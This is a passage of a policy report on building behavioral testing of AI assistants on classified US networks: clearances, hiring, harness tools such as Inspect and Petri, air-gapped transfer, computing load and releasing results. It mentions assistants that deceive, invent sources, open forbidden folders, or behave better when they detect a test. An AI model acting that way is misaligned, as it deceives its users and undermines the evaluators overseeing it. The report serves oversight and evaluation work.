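People who already have clearances can skip most of the process. Within the Pentagon, offices took up to two days in spring 2026 to accept a newcomer's existing clearance. An Air Force tester could therefore join an Army test team within a week if the team had a desk available. The council has no comparable figure for moves between departments, such as from the Pentagon to Commerce.

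These shortcuts don't help everyone. CISA, which helps the NSA run the reviews of covered frontier models, was trying to rebuild after losing about a third of its staff. DiMolfetta reported in September that roughly 250 of its prospective hires were awaiting clearance, according to the agency's chief (2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

### Who can qualify

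Applicants generally have to be US citizens. The government occasionally gives a foreigner limited access to secret information, but not to top secret.

This excludes a large part of the field. MacroPolo, a think tank, looked at where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 had earned their first degree. Among those it ranked as top-tier who worked at US institutions, about 38% had earned that degree in China and 37% in the United States. The figures measure education, not citizenship, and many of these people will have become US citizens since. People who specialize in testing model behavior may also differ from AI researchers in general. Still, an agency that recruited from the whole field might have to turn away roughly half its applicants.

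Citizenship is less of a problem for CAISI because NIST requires it for every job there. All of the center's roughly 30 employees therefore meet the basic condition for a clearance, though the number who hold one is not public.

Foreign ties can delay clearances for citizens too. Adjudicators consider whether a foreign government could put pressure on an applicant through relatives, property or business abroad. A naturalized citizen with parents in Shanghai can get a clearance, but is likely to face a longer investigation and a greater chance of refusal.

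Drug use is another obstacle. A current user of illegal drugs can't hold a clearance, and marijuana can count against an applicant even where state law allows it. The Institute for Law & AI report warns that the drug standards may disqualify people or discourage them from applying, especially in places like Silicon Valley. It suggests that agencies consider fewer years of past drug use and grant more waivers to people who pose little risk. People who never apply don't appear in any statistics, so the size of this loss is unknown.

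For testers, financial conflicts of interest may be the hardest problem. Employees of AI companies often hold stock or options in them, and federal officials generally may not work on matters that affect their finances. A researcher who joined the government with OpenAI shares could not test OpenAI's models without a waiver. Testing Anthropic's might also be a problem, since a bad result for Anthropic could be good for OpenAI. Selling the shares is unappealing for someone who plans to serve for six months, and some restrictions continue after the person leaves government.

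Someone who tests models while still employed by a developer avoids most of these rules, but has the conflict of interest that the rules exist to prevent.

### Where the skills are

A team that tests behavior needs several kinds of skill, and not all of them are rare in government.

| Skill | Use in the shipping example | Where it is mostly found |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the work | Noticing that the draft presents a disputed claim as settled | The agencies using the models |
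| Software engineering | Building the invented files, folders and messages | Developers, contractors and many agencies |
| Statistics | Working out what 14 failures in 200 runs imply | Laboratories, intelligence agencies, universities |
| Scenario design | Making the forbidden folder tempting without making the test obvious | Developers, CAISSI, a few nonprofits |
| Reading a model's behavior | Telling a deceptive answer from a confused one | Developers, CAISSI, a few nonprofits |

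The last column is a rough judgment, because nobody seems to have published an inventory of these skills. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that agencies catalog the AI experts they already employ, along with their clearances.

The report's partial description of the distribution fits the table. It says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have hundreds of researchers working on alignment, safety and security, and that the government's own teams, including those at CAISSI and the national laboratories, are generally small and overextended. So an intelligence agency could probably find three of the five skills among its own staff and would need outsiders mainly for the other two.

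Federal pay makes it hard to recruit competent testers. The standard federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. In 2025, leading developers commonly advertised safety research jobs at $300,000 or more, plus shares. Some people accept the lower pay anyway. According to the publication Transformer, CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

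Agencies can also hire outside the normal process, but each of the methods that the Institute for Law & AI report considers most promising has a catch:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers and share the cost of their salaries. It excludes for-profit companies, and so the leading developers.
- An agency can appoint a company's employee as an expert or consultant, but not to do work that its regular employees already do. This could be awkward for an agency that has a testing team and wants to enlarge it.
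- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but the agency can't split the salary with the person's employer.

Even these faster methods routinely take three to six months. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers to get technical AI staff more quickly, but did not create new powers or raise the limits on existing ones.

The Trump administration has also pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of their government jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Most were surely not AI evaluators, but some had clearances. Agencies can usually restore a clearance without starting over if the person left cleared work less than two years ago. Some of those who left in 2025 are still within that period, so they may be among the quickest people to bring back.

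### The British AI Security Institute

Britain has had more success in hiring evaluators. According to Transformer, its AI Security Institute has over three times CAISSI's staff and almost six times its funding, which would be nearly $90 million a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from CAISSI, though CAISSI may have reported its findings privately.

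In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), close to the American federal ceiling, so high pay does not explain the difference. But the institute has weaker competition, because British technology companies generally pay less than those in San Francisco. It also told foreigners they could apply.

The institute's example is less encouraging about clearances. In its job advertisements, the institute required a basic background check, preferred people who could pass a counterterrorism check, and required higher clearance only for some roles. Developed vetting, the British clearance for regular access to top secret material, normally requires ten years' residence in the UK. Most of the institute's staff can therefore do their jobs without the kind of clearance a tester in an American SCIF would need.

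Its leaders do have close ties to the parts of government that do classified work. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, as interim director. Someone with that background can explain to an intelligence agency what a behavioral test requires, and probably knows whom to ask for a secure room to run it in.

### Seating a team of twelve

Suppose an intelligence agency wants twelve people in a SCIF to test its AI assistants, and already has twelve free desks.

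To hire 12 experienced evaluators from outside, the agency would need 60 qualified applicants. This assumes that half of the applicants (30) are citizens, that half of those (15) accept the pay and the rules on shareholdings, and that 80% of those who accept (12) get a clearance and don't take another job while they wait. There may be only several hundred people in the country with this experience, so 60 is a large share of them.

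The agency could instead use a contractor's or developer's existing staff, or train people who already have clearances. The table uses the official clearance times and three months for recruiting outsiders, which is the bottom of the range for expedited hiring. The three months for training and one month for compartments and accounts are guesses.

| | New government hires | Contractor's or developer's staff | Cleared staff, retrained |
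|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the people | 3 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Top secret clearance | 5 months | 8 months | None |
| Training in evaluation | None | None | 3 months |
| Compartments and accounts | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 9 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| New models in that time | 24 | About 27 | About 13 |

The last row is based on each of the Pentagon's eight vendors releasing a model every three months. On these assumptions, none of the teams would be ready for either of the next two models.

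The nine-month figure is probably optimistic. It uses an average that leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, and a group of twelve has about a 72% chance of including at least one such case. The ten-month figure assumes that the company already has its own clearance.

Retraining is the quickest option, but three months may not be enough to learn how to design a subtle scenario or recognize deception. The agency could end up with a team that runs tests on time but misses the most worrying failures. An experienced evaluator would have to learn how intelligence assessments work, but would have plenty of time to do so while waiting for clearance.

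A mixed team looks better than any of these. The agency could retrain nine of its own people and hire three experienced evaluators, which would require only 15 qualified applicants. While the three waited for their clearances, they could teach the nine on the low side, using invented files. The nine would start testing in the SCIF after a few months, and their teachers would join them later in the year. Until then, the teachers could discuss anything the agency could declassify.

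The long wait comes mainly at the beginning, since a team that stays together can test one model after another. Liu's rough estimate for the research centers implied at least one staff-year per evaluation, so a team of twelve might manage a dozen evaluations a year. Testing 32 models in a year would take about three such teams even if each model needed only one evaluation, but that is still fewer than 40 people. The shortage is of particular skills, and it looks much less severe if only a quarter of each team are experienced evaluators.

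### Tech Force

The administration's main program for hiring technologists is the US Tech Force, run by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civilian workforce. It places early-career software and data engineers in agencies for two years.

Tech Force got off to a slow start. In December 2025, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, hoped to have 1,000 people, possibly by the end of March. In late May, the program had hired about 200 people, about ten of whom had started work, and was aiming for 300 to 500 workers by the end of the summer, according to FedScoop (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* that about 500 had started by mid-November.

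That is half the original goal, but it isn't bad by federal standards. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

Finding candidates does not seem to have been the main difficulty. On June 2, when almost none of the Tech Force had started, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that they could immediately hire 1,829 qualified technology candidates from Tech Force and several other recruiting efforts.

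Tech Force could supply engineers to build simulated files and tools, but its early-career recruits are unlikely to have much experience testing models for deception. The program expanded under Executive Order 14409 to recruit cybersecurity specialists. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes a Pentagon branch of the program that also seeks software engineers. Nobody has said publicly how many members of either program test AI models or work on classified networks.

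The two-year term is another drawback. An engineer who waits six months for a top secret clearance, access to compartments and a desk has 18 months left to work inside the SCIF.

Some members of the US Tech Force come from private companies that have agreed to take them back (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*, 2025). This makes it easier to attract experienced people. But an engineer who expects to return to an AI developer may be reluctant to fail its model, and perhaps too eager to fail a competitor's.

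### The reserve of outside experts

In NSPM-11, the White House also called for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government, who would help with AI and national security when needed. OPM had until October 3 to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, so it could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone.

There is no public sign that the reserve has any members. The best evidence of progress is a draft recruitment site at scout.gov. OPM published it briefly on December 1, according to Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which retells a report in The Washington Sun. An OPM spokesperson said that staff had published the draft by mistake, but that it reflected Trump's order from the summer to gather outside AI talent. So OPM has begun work on the reserve, but apparently had not opened applications as of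 early December.

The draft described volunteers who would keep their ordinary jobs and advise the Pentagon in emergencies. They would explain where advanced models "are reliable, where they fail", and what this means for critical systems. Behavioral evaluation has a similar purpose, but advising on failures is different from running tests to measure them.

Applicants would have to be citizens who already have security clearances, so an uncleared specialist in deceptive models could not join. If OPM keeps this rule, the reserve will make existing cleared evaluators easier to call on but will not increase their number. Many of them presumably work for government contractors already.

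O'Brien and colleagues proposed a more ambitious plan, a reserve corps that would recruit from companies, universities and nonprofits and get people cleared before a crisis, when the long wait does less harm. Members would train together and have pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The government would still have to pay for investigations of people it might never call up, and find a sponsor willing to certify that they needed access.

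Conflicts of interest would remain. According to the draft site, volunteers would probably be "special government employees", a temporary status that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team also used. Officials said that volunteers would not advise on matters involving their own employers. If so, a volunteer from Anthropic could not help with Claude, the model they know best. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, said of unpaid roles under the ethics rules, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult."

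Small Wars Journal called the reserve "novel and untested" and expected trouble with clearance times, intellectual property and competition from private-sector salaries. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists objected that the government needs more than a temporary "band aid" of outside advisers. Part-time volunteers depend on permanent staff to notice problems and call them in.

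The reserve would also be too small for routine testing. If each volunteer gave 20 working days a year, an agency would need 156 of them to keep twelve seats filled. The agency could more practically use a few volunteers to review its scenarios or read the transcripts its own testers found puzzling.

### Rotations and training

Without waiting for the reserve, agencies can write contracts that keep cleared experts on call, which O'Brien and colleagues also suggest. Federally funded research centers are well suited to this, since many of their staff already work with secret material.

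Small Wars Journal mentions an existing arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists work inside the agency, helping to evaluate commercial models and protect them from attack. If the description is accurate, this is the closest known precedent for bringing a developer's experts to a classified network to test models. The journal does not say how many specialists there are or whether their evaluations cover behavior. The company's dispute with the Pentagon may also have ended the arrangement.

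Private organizations can help with recruitment. In June, Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced technical and policy people in federal offices on a faster schedule. A fellowship can find a suitable person and arrange the salary, but the agency still has to obtain the clearance.

NSPM-11 provides at least a starting point for training cleared staff. The White House gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence until October 3 to create an AI curriculum for national security personnel, which is supposed to teach them to use AI properly and to understand what the leading models can and can't do. It is unconfirmed whether the curriculum exists yet, and the memorandum does not require it to cover the design of behavioral tests. Adding that subject would be fairly cheap, because CAISSI's staff could teach it in an ordinary classroom, using invented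 files, without any new clearances.

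## Whether the testing tools can run on an isolated network

A cleared team working in a SCIF still needs an evaluation harness, and most harnesses are designed to use an internet connection. They download code from public code repositories and send transcripts to AI companies' servers for scoring. Testers have to replace those connections or run the tests somewhere else.

Inspect is a widely used harness that the UK AI Security Institute created and offers for free. According to its documentation, Inspect has built-in parts for tool use, long conversations and scoring by a judge model. A team could run the shipping example on it without writing much software of its own.

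### From a public repository to a top secret network

Suppose an agency wants to move Inspect from its public code repository to a top secret network. The fullest public account of how the Pentagon vets outside software describes Iron Bank, a store of over 1,000 vetted packages. Platform One, an Air Force software program, runs it. Each package is a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The move would go roughly as follows, with steps 1 to 4 based on Platform One's *Understanding the Pipeline*:

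1. **List the dependencies.** The team picks one version of Inspect and lists every outside file it needs. Each entry includes a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Iron Bank downloads the files and compares the checksums.
2. **Build offline.** Iron Bank assembles the container on machines that can reach only the listed files, its own existing packages and controlled copies of public code libraries. If the build tries to reach anything else on the internet, it fails.
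3. **Scan.** Automated tools look for malware, known security flaws and unsafe settings, and make an inventory of the components.
4. **Explain, sign and publish.** The people maintaining the container fix each flaw or explain why it is harmless. Iron Bank then scores the overall risk and adds a digital signature.
5. **Get approval.** The officials responsible for the top secret network decide whether Inspect may run there.
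6. **Transfer.** Staff carry the files to the classified network, usually after more checks. Spectro Cloud, a company that sells software for such networks, describes scanning, validating and re-signing all files before a one-way transfer in *AI/ML enablement for national security missions*.
7. **Install.** Staff load the container into an internal store, connect it to the assistant, and try it on a few scenarios with known answers.

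Iron Bank covers only part of the harness's route to a classified network. According to Platform One's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Iron Bank operates only at Impact Level 2, the level for public and other low-sensitivity information, though staff are working on Levels 5 and 6. Top secret networks are above all of these levels. Platform One also does not accept products that the government built for itself, so an agency that wrote its own harness would need another route. The intelligence agencies may well have their own pipelines with different rules.

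Platform One's *Overview* explains that Iron Bank containers have no authority to operate, the formal permission granted through security accreditation, and that each program must judge the risk for itself. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* lists further security priorities for AI models and the infrastructure they run on. These could apply to a testing harness that includes its own judge model, since the harness would then be an AI system too.

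Platform One publishes deadlines for fixing flaws but no typical time for vetting a container. Under its *Acceptance Baseline Criteria*, maintainers have 5 days to explain a critical flaw and 15 days to fix it. They have 60 days to explain a low-severity flaw and 360 days to fix it. The time for a new container depends largely on its contributor, and parts of the process need a lot of manual work. Nobody seems to have published average times for approval or transfer, and these times probably vary a great deal between networks.

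### The same again for every update

The British institute released *inspect-ai 0.3.224* on May 20, 2026 and *0.3.271* on September 26, an average of one version number every 2.7 days. If approval and transfer took 30 days, the copy on the classified network would always be about 11 versions behind the latest release.

Most of those updates won't matter to an agency. It could freeze one version for three months, which would also make results easier to compare. But some updates add support for new models, and others fix security flaws. An agency that followed Iron Bank's rules would have to fix a critical flaw within 15 days, so it could not wait three months to update.

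The agency can avoid some of the delay by separating the test scenarios from the testing software. A scenario is mostly text, made up of a request, some invented documents and a list of failures. Staff can scan text faster than they can vet software, or they can write the scenarios on the classified network and skip the transfer. The testing software then needs a new approval only when its code changes.

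All of this favors testers who already work with the network's approving officials. An agency testing its own assistant has to persuade its own colleagues, while CAISSI or an outside assessor has to persuade another organization's officials on each new network.

### What stops working without the internet

| Ordinary arrangement | Substitute on an isolated network | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A judge model on a company's servers | A model already on the network, or an open-weight one | More scoring mistakes, or a conflict of interest |
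| An auditor model that plays the user and invents the tools' replies | A local model, or a recorded script | Less convincing tests, or less flexible ones |
| Live websites and outside services | Saved pages and imitation tools | Staff time to build them and keep them current |
| Code downloaded during the test | An internal library of approved code | Old versions and missing packages |

The judge is the easiest of these to replace. Commercial models are already on some classified networks. More were due after the Pentagon's May agreements with several technology firms, but Obis (2026) reported in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* that the timing was unclear. An agency with models from two vendors could have one judge the other. No model would then grade itself, but each vendor might gain if the other's product did badly.

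An open-weight judge has no such stake, but its weights may not fit in a container because Iron Bank limits containers to 20 gigabytes. At two bytes for each number in the model, a container can hold about 10 billion numbers, and strong open-weight models often have hundreds of billions. Their weights would have to be transferred separately from the container. In its *NVIDIA NIM air-gap deployment guide*, the software vendor DataRobot has customers copy containers into one internal store and model weights into another.

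How much does a weaker judge matter? Suppose the assistant fails in 280 of 4,000 runs, or 7%. A strong judge that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs would report 303 failures, or 7.6%. A weaker one that catches 80% and wrongly flags 5% would report 410, or about 10%. (These error rates are invented.) Testers can correct for this if they know how often the judge errs:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

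For the weaker judge, this gives (10.25% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 7%. Cleared staff would have to score a sample of runs by hand to learn the error rates. The correction recovers the overall rate but doesn't identify the 56 failures that the judge missed, which could include the subtlest deceptions. However, testers don't need a judge to find the runs in which the assistant opened the other team's folder.

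### Automated auditors

The auditor is harder to replace. Anthropic launched Petri, a tool for automated behavioral testing, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. Petri comes closer than any other well-known public tool to what the shipping example needs.

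Petri uses three models, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. A tester writes a paragraph describing a situation. The auditor model invents a user to fit the situation, then writes standing instructions for the target, the model under test, and holds a conversation with it. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, plus any that testers add.

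The auditor also makes up what the tools return, as *A Multi-Agent Extension for Petri* explains. When the target searches for a cargo manifest, the auditor has to write one. A weak local auditor might write a manifest in which the ship arrives before it leaves, and the target could conclude that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Meridian Labs offers an optional filter for unrealistic auditor output, and one of the judge's scoring dimensions is whether the target noticed the test. Both checks help only if the models running them are good enough.

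An agency could instead run Petri on the low side with the best available auditor, save the messages and documents it writes, and replay them on the classified network. The documents would be just as good when replayed, but the conversation would be worse, because a script can't answer if the assistant asks which shipping company the analyst means. A reasonable compromise is to reuse the saved documents and let a local model improvise only the analyst's side of the conversation.

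A commercial model may also refuse to act as the auditor. Meridian Labs warns that AI companies may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, and an auditor sometimes has to send such requests. A vendor's safeguards on a classified network could interrupt a test in the same way, so the agency would want the contract to allow testing.

### Simulated files, tools and websites

The real shipping assistant runs on an isolated network and can't browse the web, so tests without internet access can still be realistic. The testers need to imitate only its file, drafting and message tools.

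The UK AI Security Institute has published plug-ins for Inspect that testers could use to create sandboxes, closed environments in which an agent can act without affecting real systems. The institute made them because existing sandboxes might let an agent run code but not use files or the internet. CAISI's imitation office software could supply the mail and documents for the tests.

The invented files have to suit the task. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) gives the example of analysts who ask about missiles when the system mostly holds documents about tanks. Almost any model will give them poor answers. If testers filled the shipping folder carelessly, their results would reflect gaps in the files instead of the model's behavior.

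Some tests may need a more elaborate simulation. Because troops increasingly work with AI agents, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has asked for a simulated marketplace that would show whether agents collaborate or deceive one another. A self-contained marketplace could in principle run offline, but DARPA's is still only a plan.

### What the tools can do offline

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, can run without any outside service. It has built-in support for over 20 model providers and for three systems that run models on the user's own machines. The institute's sample command for one of these systems uses an access token for Hugging Face, a public site that hosts open-weight models. On an isolated network, staff would have to bring the weights in beforehand and point Inspect to the local copy.

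Petri runs on top of Inspect, so it should be able to use local models in all three roles. But Meridian Labs' introductory instructions rely on a public code library and companies' paid services. Anthropic's latest version of Petri separates the auditor from the target, which should make it easier to swap in a different auditor. An add-on called Dish tests a model with its real standing instructions and the real software around it. The shipping assistant's instructions and software are on the classified network, so Dish would have to run there.

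The Norwegian research organization Simula designed SimpleAudit for local use, and Norway's health directorate collaborated on it. According to Simula, the tool depends on only two outside packages, can test open models with no outside service, and sends no user data elsewhere by default. That would make it much easier to vet than Petri. In its own comparison, Simula puts Petri's token cost at about 1.7 times SimpleAudit's, but describes Petri as the tool for discovering new problems and SimpleAudit as the one for comparing scores. An agency might use SimpleAudit to check whether an updated assistant got worse, and Petri to look for other problems.

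NIST's Dioptra is a platform for testing machine learning models, particularly under attack. It is fairly easy to move onto an isolated network. NIST's *Download the Container Images* lists sizes for five containers, which total about 10 gigabytes, and each is well under Iron Bank's limit. NIST signs the containers, so users can check with a public key that nobody has tampered with them. But a team would have to add the scenarios, simulated tools and scoring that the shipping example needs.

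The Pentagon's toolkits mostly suit kinds of AI other than assistants. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) develops them through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which the office's testing page still recommends. The tools in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) include software that alters data to imitate real sensor conditions and software that highlights which parts of a picture influenced a model. These help test a model that looks for missile launchers in photographs, but they would not reveal that an assistant had invented a source. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, a contractor that built some of the tools, describes Pentagon testing as fragmented, with different programs making tools that may not work together.

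| Tool | Usable offline? | Fit for the shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Yes, with local models | Good, once the team writes the scenarios |
| Petri | Probably, with strong local models | Good for finding unexpected failures |
| SimpleAudit | Yes, by design | Partial; best for comparing versions |
| Dioptra | Probably, once staff transfer its containers | Poor without much extra work |
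| JATIC tools | Unconfirmed | Poor; mostly for other kinds of AI |

No public document appears to confirm that any of these tools is approved for a US classified network. Viewing Iron Bank's full catalog requires an account, and a listing there would not show that a tool has this approval. Agencies may already be using Inspect on classified networks, and would have no reason to announce it.

In March, the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office asked companies for a harness meant to fill this gap, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reported that they wanted one design that would accept any vendor's model and keep testing new models as they came out. According to DefenseScoop, the request also covered automated attacks on models, simulated network failures, and hard-to-game tests for secret and top secret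 work. Companies had until March 24 to respond. If the agencies bought such a harness, the same product could be approved for each network, and testers could reuse one another's scenarios.

### The computing load

Suppose the agency expands the shipping test to 200 scenarios and runs each one 20 times, with 30 turns per run. This produces 4,000 records and 120,000 turns. AI models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the assistant writes 1,000 tokens a turn, it writes 120 million in all. At 5,000 tokens a second across all the runs in progress, writing them takes 24,000 seconds, or about 6.7 hours.

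At each turn the assistant also rereads everything it wrote before, which adds up to 435,000 tokens over one run (0 + 1,000 + 2,000 and so on, up to 29,000). Models read much faster than they write, and the table assumes they read ten times as fast. It also assumes that the judge reads each record once and writes a 500-token verdict.

| Work | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant writes | 120 million | 6.7 hours |
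| Assistant rereads its earlier turns | 1.74 billion | 9.7 hours |
| Judge reads the records | 120 million | 0.7 hours |
| Judge writes its verdicts | 2 million | 0.1 hours |
| Total | About 2 billion | About 17 hours |

Long documents in the case folder would add to the reading. But servers can often save their work from earlier turns, which would remove most of the rereading and cut the total from 17 hours to between seven and eight. A live auditor that reads and writes as much as the assistant would raise the 17 hours to about 33.

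Meridian Labs' experience suggests a similar scale. Its standard audit has over 170 conversations of up to 30 turns and typically takes a few hours. The agency's test has about 24 times as many conversations, so at three hours per standard audit it would take about three days, or less if more conversations ran at once.

Testing all 32 new models that the Pentagon's eight vendors might release in a year, at 33 hours each, would take about 1,060 hours, or 12% of the year. One set of chips could therefore easily handle the tests for one assistant, mostly at night when analysts don't need the chips. Tests for ten assistants would take more than a year of computing time.

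On a network that already runs the assistant, getting the testing software approved seems to be a bigger obstacle than finding computing power. The test takes a day or two, while even a fast approval of new software could take weeks. Computing is the bigger obstacle where the network lacks chips that can run the new model, as happened with the newest versions of ChatGPT in May. Analysts can't use the model there either, so it does no harm while it remains untested. CAISSI would probably have to borrow classified computing for every test, which puts it in a weaker position than an agency with its own chips or a laboratory with a machine like Venado.

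### Getting results back out

Once the testing harness is on the isolated network, its results usually still have to get out, because someone outside has to fix the problems it finds. Records of tests on real intelligence files are classified, and even records of tests on invented files generally need a review before they leave, since a real name or file path could have slipped in.

The amount of text makes a full review impractical. Each record in the computing example contains about 30,000 tokens, or 22,500 words, and takes an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. One person would need about 6,000 hours, or three working years, to read all 4,000 records, and about ten weeks to read only the 280 failed runs. Reading ten well-chosen failures would take 15 hours, so the agency would probably send out a few examples and a table of counts.

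Scores are easier to release than the explanations for them. Petri's judge cites particular messages when it explains each score, so an explanation could repeat a sentence from a secret report. A reviewer might approve "overstated the evidence, 9 out of 10" and delete the explanation. Counts can also be sensitive if together they reveal which tasks an agency gives its assistant or how to make the assistant fail.

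Developers may therefore never see the failure they need to fix. A cleared engineer can rebuild the case with invented files, but the assistant may not fail on them. Suppose it opens the wrong folder in 7% of runs on the classified network and in none of 200 runs of the rebuilt case outside it. The difference is too large to be chance, so something about the real setting contributes to the failure, perhaps the agency's instructions, the length of the real documents or an older version of the model. The engineer then has to change these one at a time on the classified network to find the cause.

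If the Inspect harness crashes on a top secret network, the agency can't simply post the error log on the public site where the British institute that maintains Inspect fixes bugs. Someone on the cleared team has to understand the code well enough to repair it or to reproduce the crash outside the network.

### The roadmap, the test range and the exchanges

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered two projects that could make it easier to run testing tools on isolated networks. The first is a roadmap to give every national security agency adequate access to advanced computing. It should include new high-security computing facilities and an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The president's science adviser and the budget director had 90 days to develop the roadmap, until September 3, 2026. (Small Wars Journal lists it among the 120-day tasks, but the deadline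 in the memorandum is 90 days.)

The idea of a test range predates NSPM-11. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI and autonomy proving ground at the Pentagon. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the work was to start by defining the technical, geographic, security and resource requirements. NSPM-11 does not make clear whether its test range is the same project.

The memorandum does not describe what the range would contain. For behavioral tests, the most useful version would have an approved harness, strong judge and auditor models, and imitations of common office tools, all on a classified network that several agencies could use. An agency could then bring a copy of its assistant to the range instead of assembling all this itself. A range built for drones and target recognition would be little help to the analysts in the shipping example.

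The other project is a set of "joint AI data and model exchanges" that agencies can reach from several separately protected networks. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA director had until October 3 to "initiate" them. The memorandum describes the exchanges as serving shared missions and does not mention testing, but agencies could use them to share judge models, invented files and scenarios. A test written at one agency would then not have to go through the whole transfer process again at the next.

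There is no public sign that officials finished the roadmap, opened a test range or started the exchanges. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish the roadmap or announce the exchanges, so the lack of public information is weak evidence either way. The White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) in August, shortly before the roadmap was due, but that is a separate document required by a 2022 law.

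Agencies also had until October 3 to update their purchasing rules so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. The memorandum does not order a similar change for test software. A new model could reach a classified network within the Pentagon's 30 days, before the update that the harness needs to test it is approved.

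## Whether tests outside the classified network are enough

If tests on unclassified networks could show how a model will behave on classified ones, the shortage of cleared testers and the delays in getting test software would matter much less. Each agency would need only a few people with access to the classified network to install the assistant and watch for unexpected behavior.

One argument for relying on outside tests is that copying a model's weights onto a classified network doesn't change them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade or change on its own. If a model invents a source in 3% of drafts on an ordinary server, it should do so about as often on a classified server at Fort Meade, given the same requests and documents.

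Outside testers also have more help. Several groups can test the same public model, read one another's transcripts and debate the scoring, using the newest test harness and the strongest judge model. On a classified network, a handful of people may have to do the same work with older tools.

Most secret tasks have unclassified equivalents. The shipping test needs two conflicting documents, a short deadline and a folder with the wrong permissions, and none of these has to be secret. Testers could write the forty documents themselves and mark them "top secret", and the model would have no obvious way to tell a well-made fake from a real intelligence report.

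*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. Most safety tests are poor guides to how often a model will misbehave in real use, because they cover too few situations, those situations are unrepresentative, and the tests are easy to recognize as tests. Carroll simulated a model's deployment before its release and got informative estimates of how often it misbehaved afterwards. The simulation was still informative when it started from public chat datasets, so outsiders could use the method without a company's private logs.

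Even if public chats are a good guide to how the public uses a model, they may be a poor guide to how intelligence analysts use one, because few members of the public ask a chatbot to assess a missile shipment from a folder of conflicting reports. If public chats were a good guide to analysts' use too, agencies would need very little testing capacity inside the classified network.

### What can differ inside

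The weakest part of the case for relying on outside tests is the assumption that the classified model is the same as the public one. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". Fine-tuning is further training, so that version's weights differ from the public one's.

Anthropic trained its government models partly to refuse less. Its June 2025 announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, says they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defense documents. Anthropic's complaint says they are also less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis.

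Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that these models went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gave no results. The same tests may need different scoring, because a refusal that counts as a pass for the public version can be a failure for an analyst's assistant.

The safeguards around the model differ too. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, which the government version's monitor can't do. A tester using the public product might therefore see the safeguards stop activity that wouldn't be stopped on a classified network.

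Government users may also ask for things that public tests seldom include. Anthropic's 2025 page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* names foreign intelligence analysis as the only use that selected agencies might be allowed beyond the ordinary rules. According to the court, by January 2026 the rules for the Pentagon's suppliers also permitted offensive hacking and some kinds of intelligence collection. According to the complaint, neither Claude nor the government version has been trained or tested for lethal autonomous warfare, so the company's tests offer no assurance about that use.

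OpenAI's models may differ less inside and outside the classified network, because OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards in place. It said other developers had reduced or removed theirs. But it did not say whether the Pentagon would get exactly the same model as the public. Google's filters may differ, since the government can ask for changes.

According to NIST, CAISI often tests versions of models with reduced safeguards. These tests help show what a model can do, but the results may describe a version that neither the public nor any agency uses.

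Developers write little about the other differences on their public pages, because each agency sets up its own assistant and the developers see little or nothing of it in use.

| What can differ | What is public | Possible effect on the shipping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The classified copy can lag behind the public one | It still has a fault that the developer has fixed elsewhere |
| Standing instructions | Agencies don't publish them | Told always to give a firm answer, it hides the conflict between two documents |
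| Tools | Anthropic considers models that act through tools riskier than chatbots | It can open the other team's folder, which a chatbot couldn't |
| Data | Secret | Long, badly scanned reports lead it to guess |
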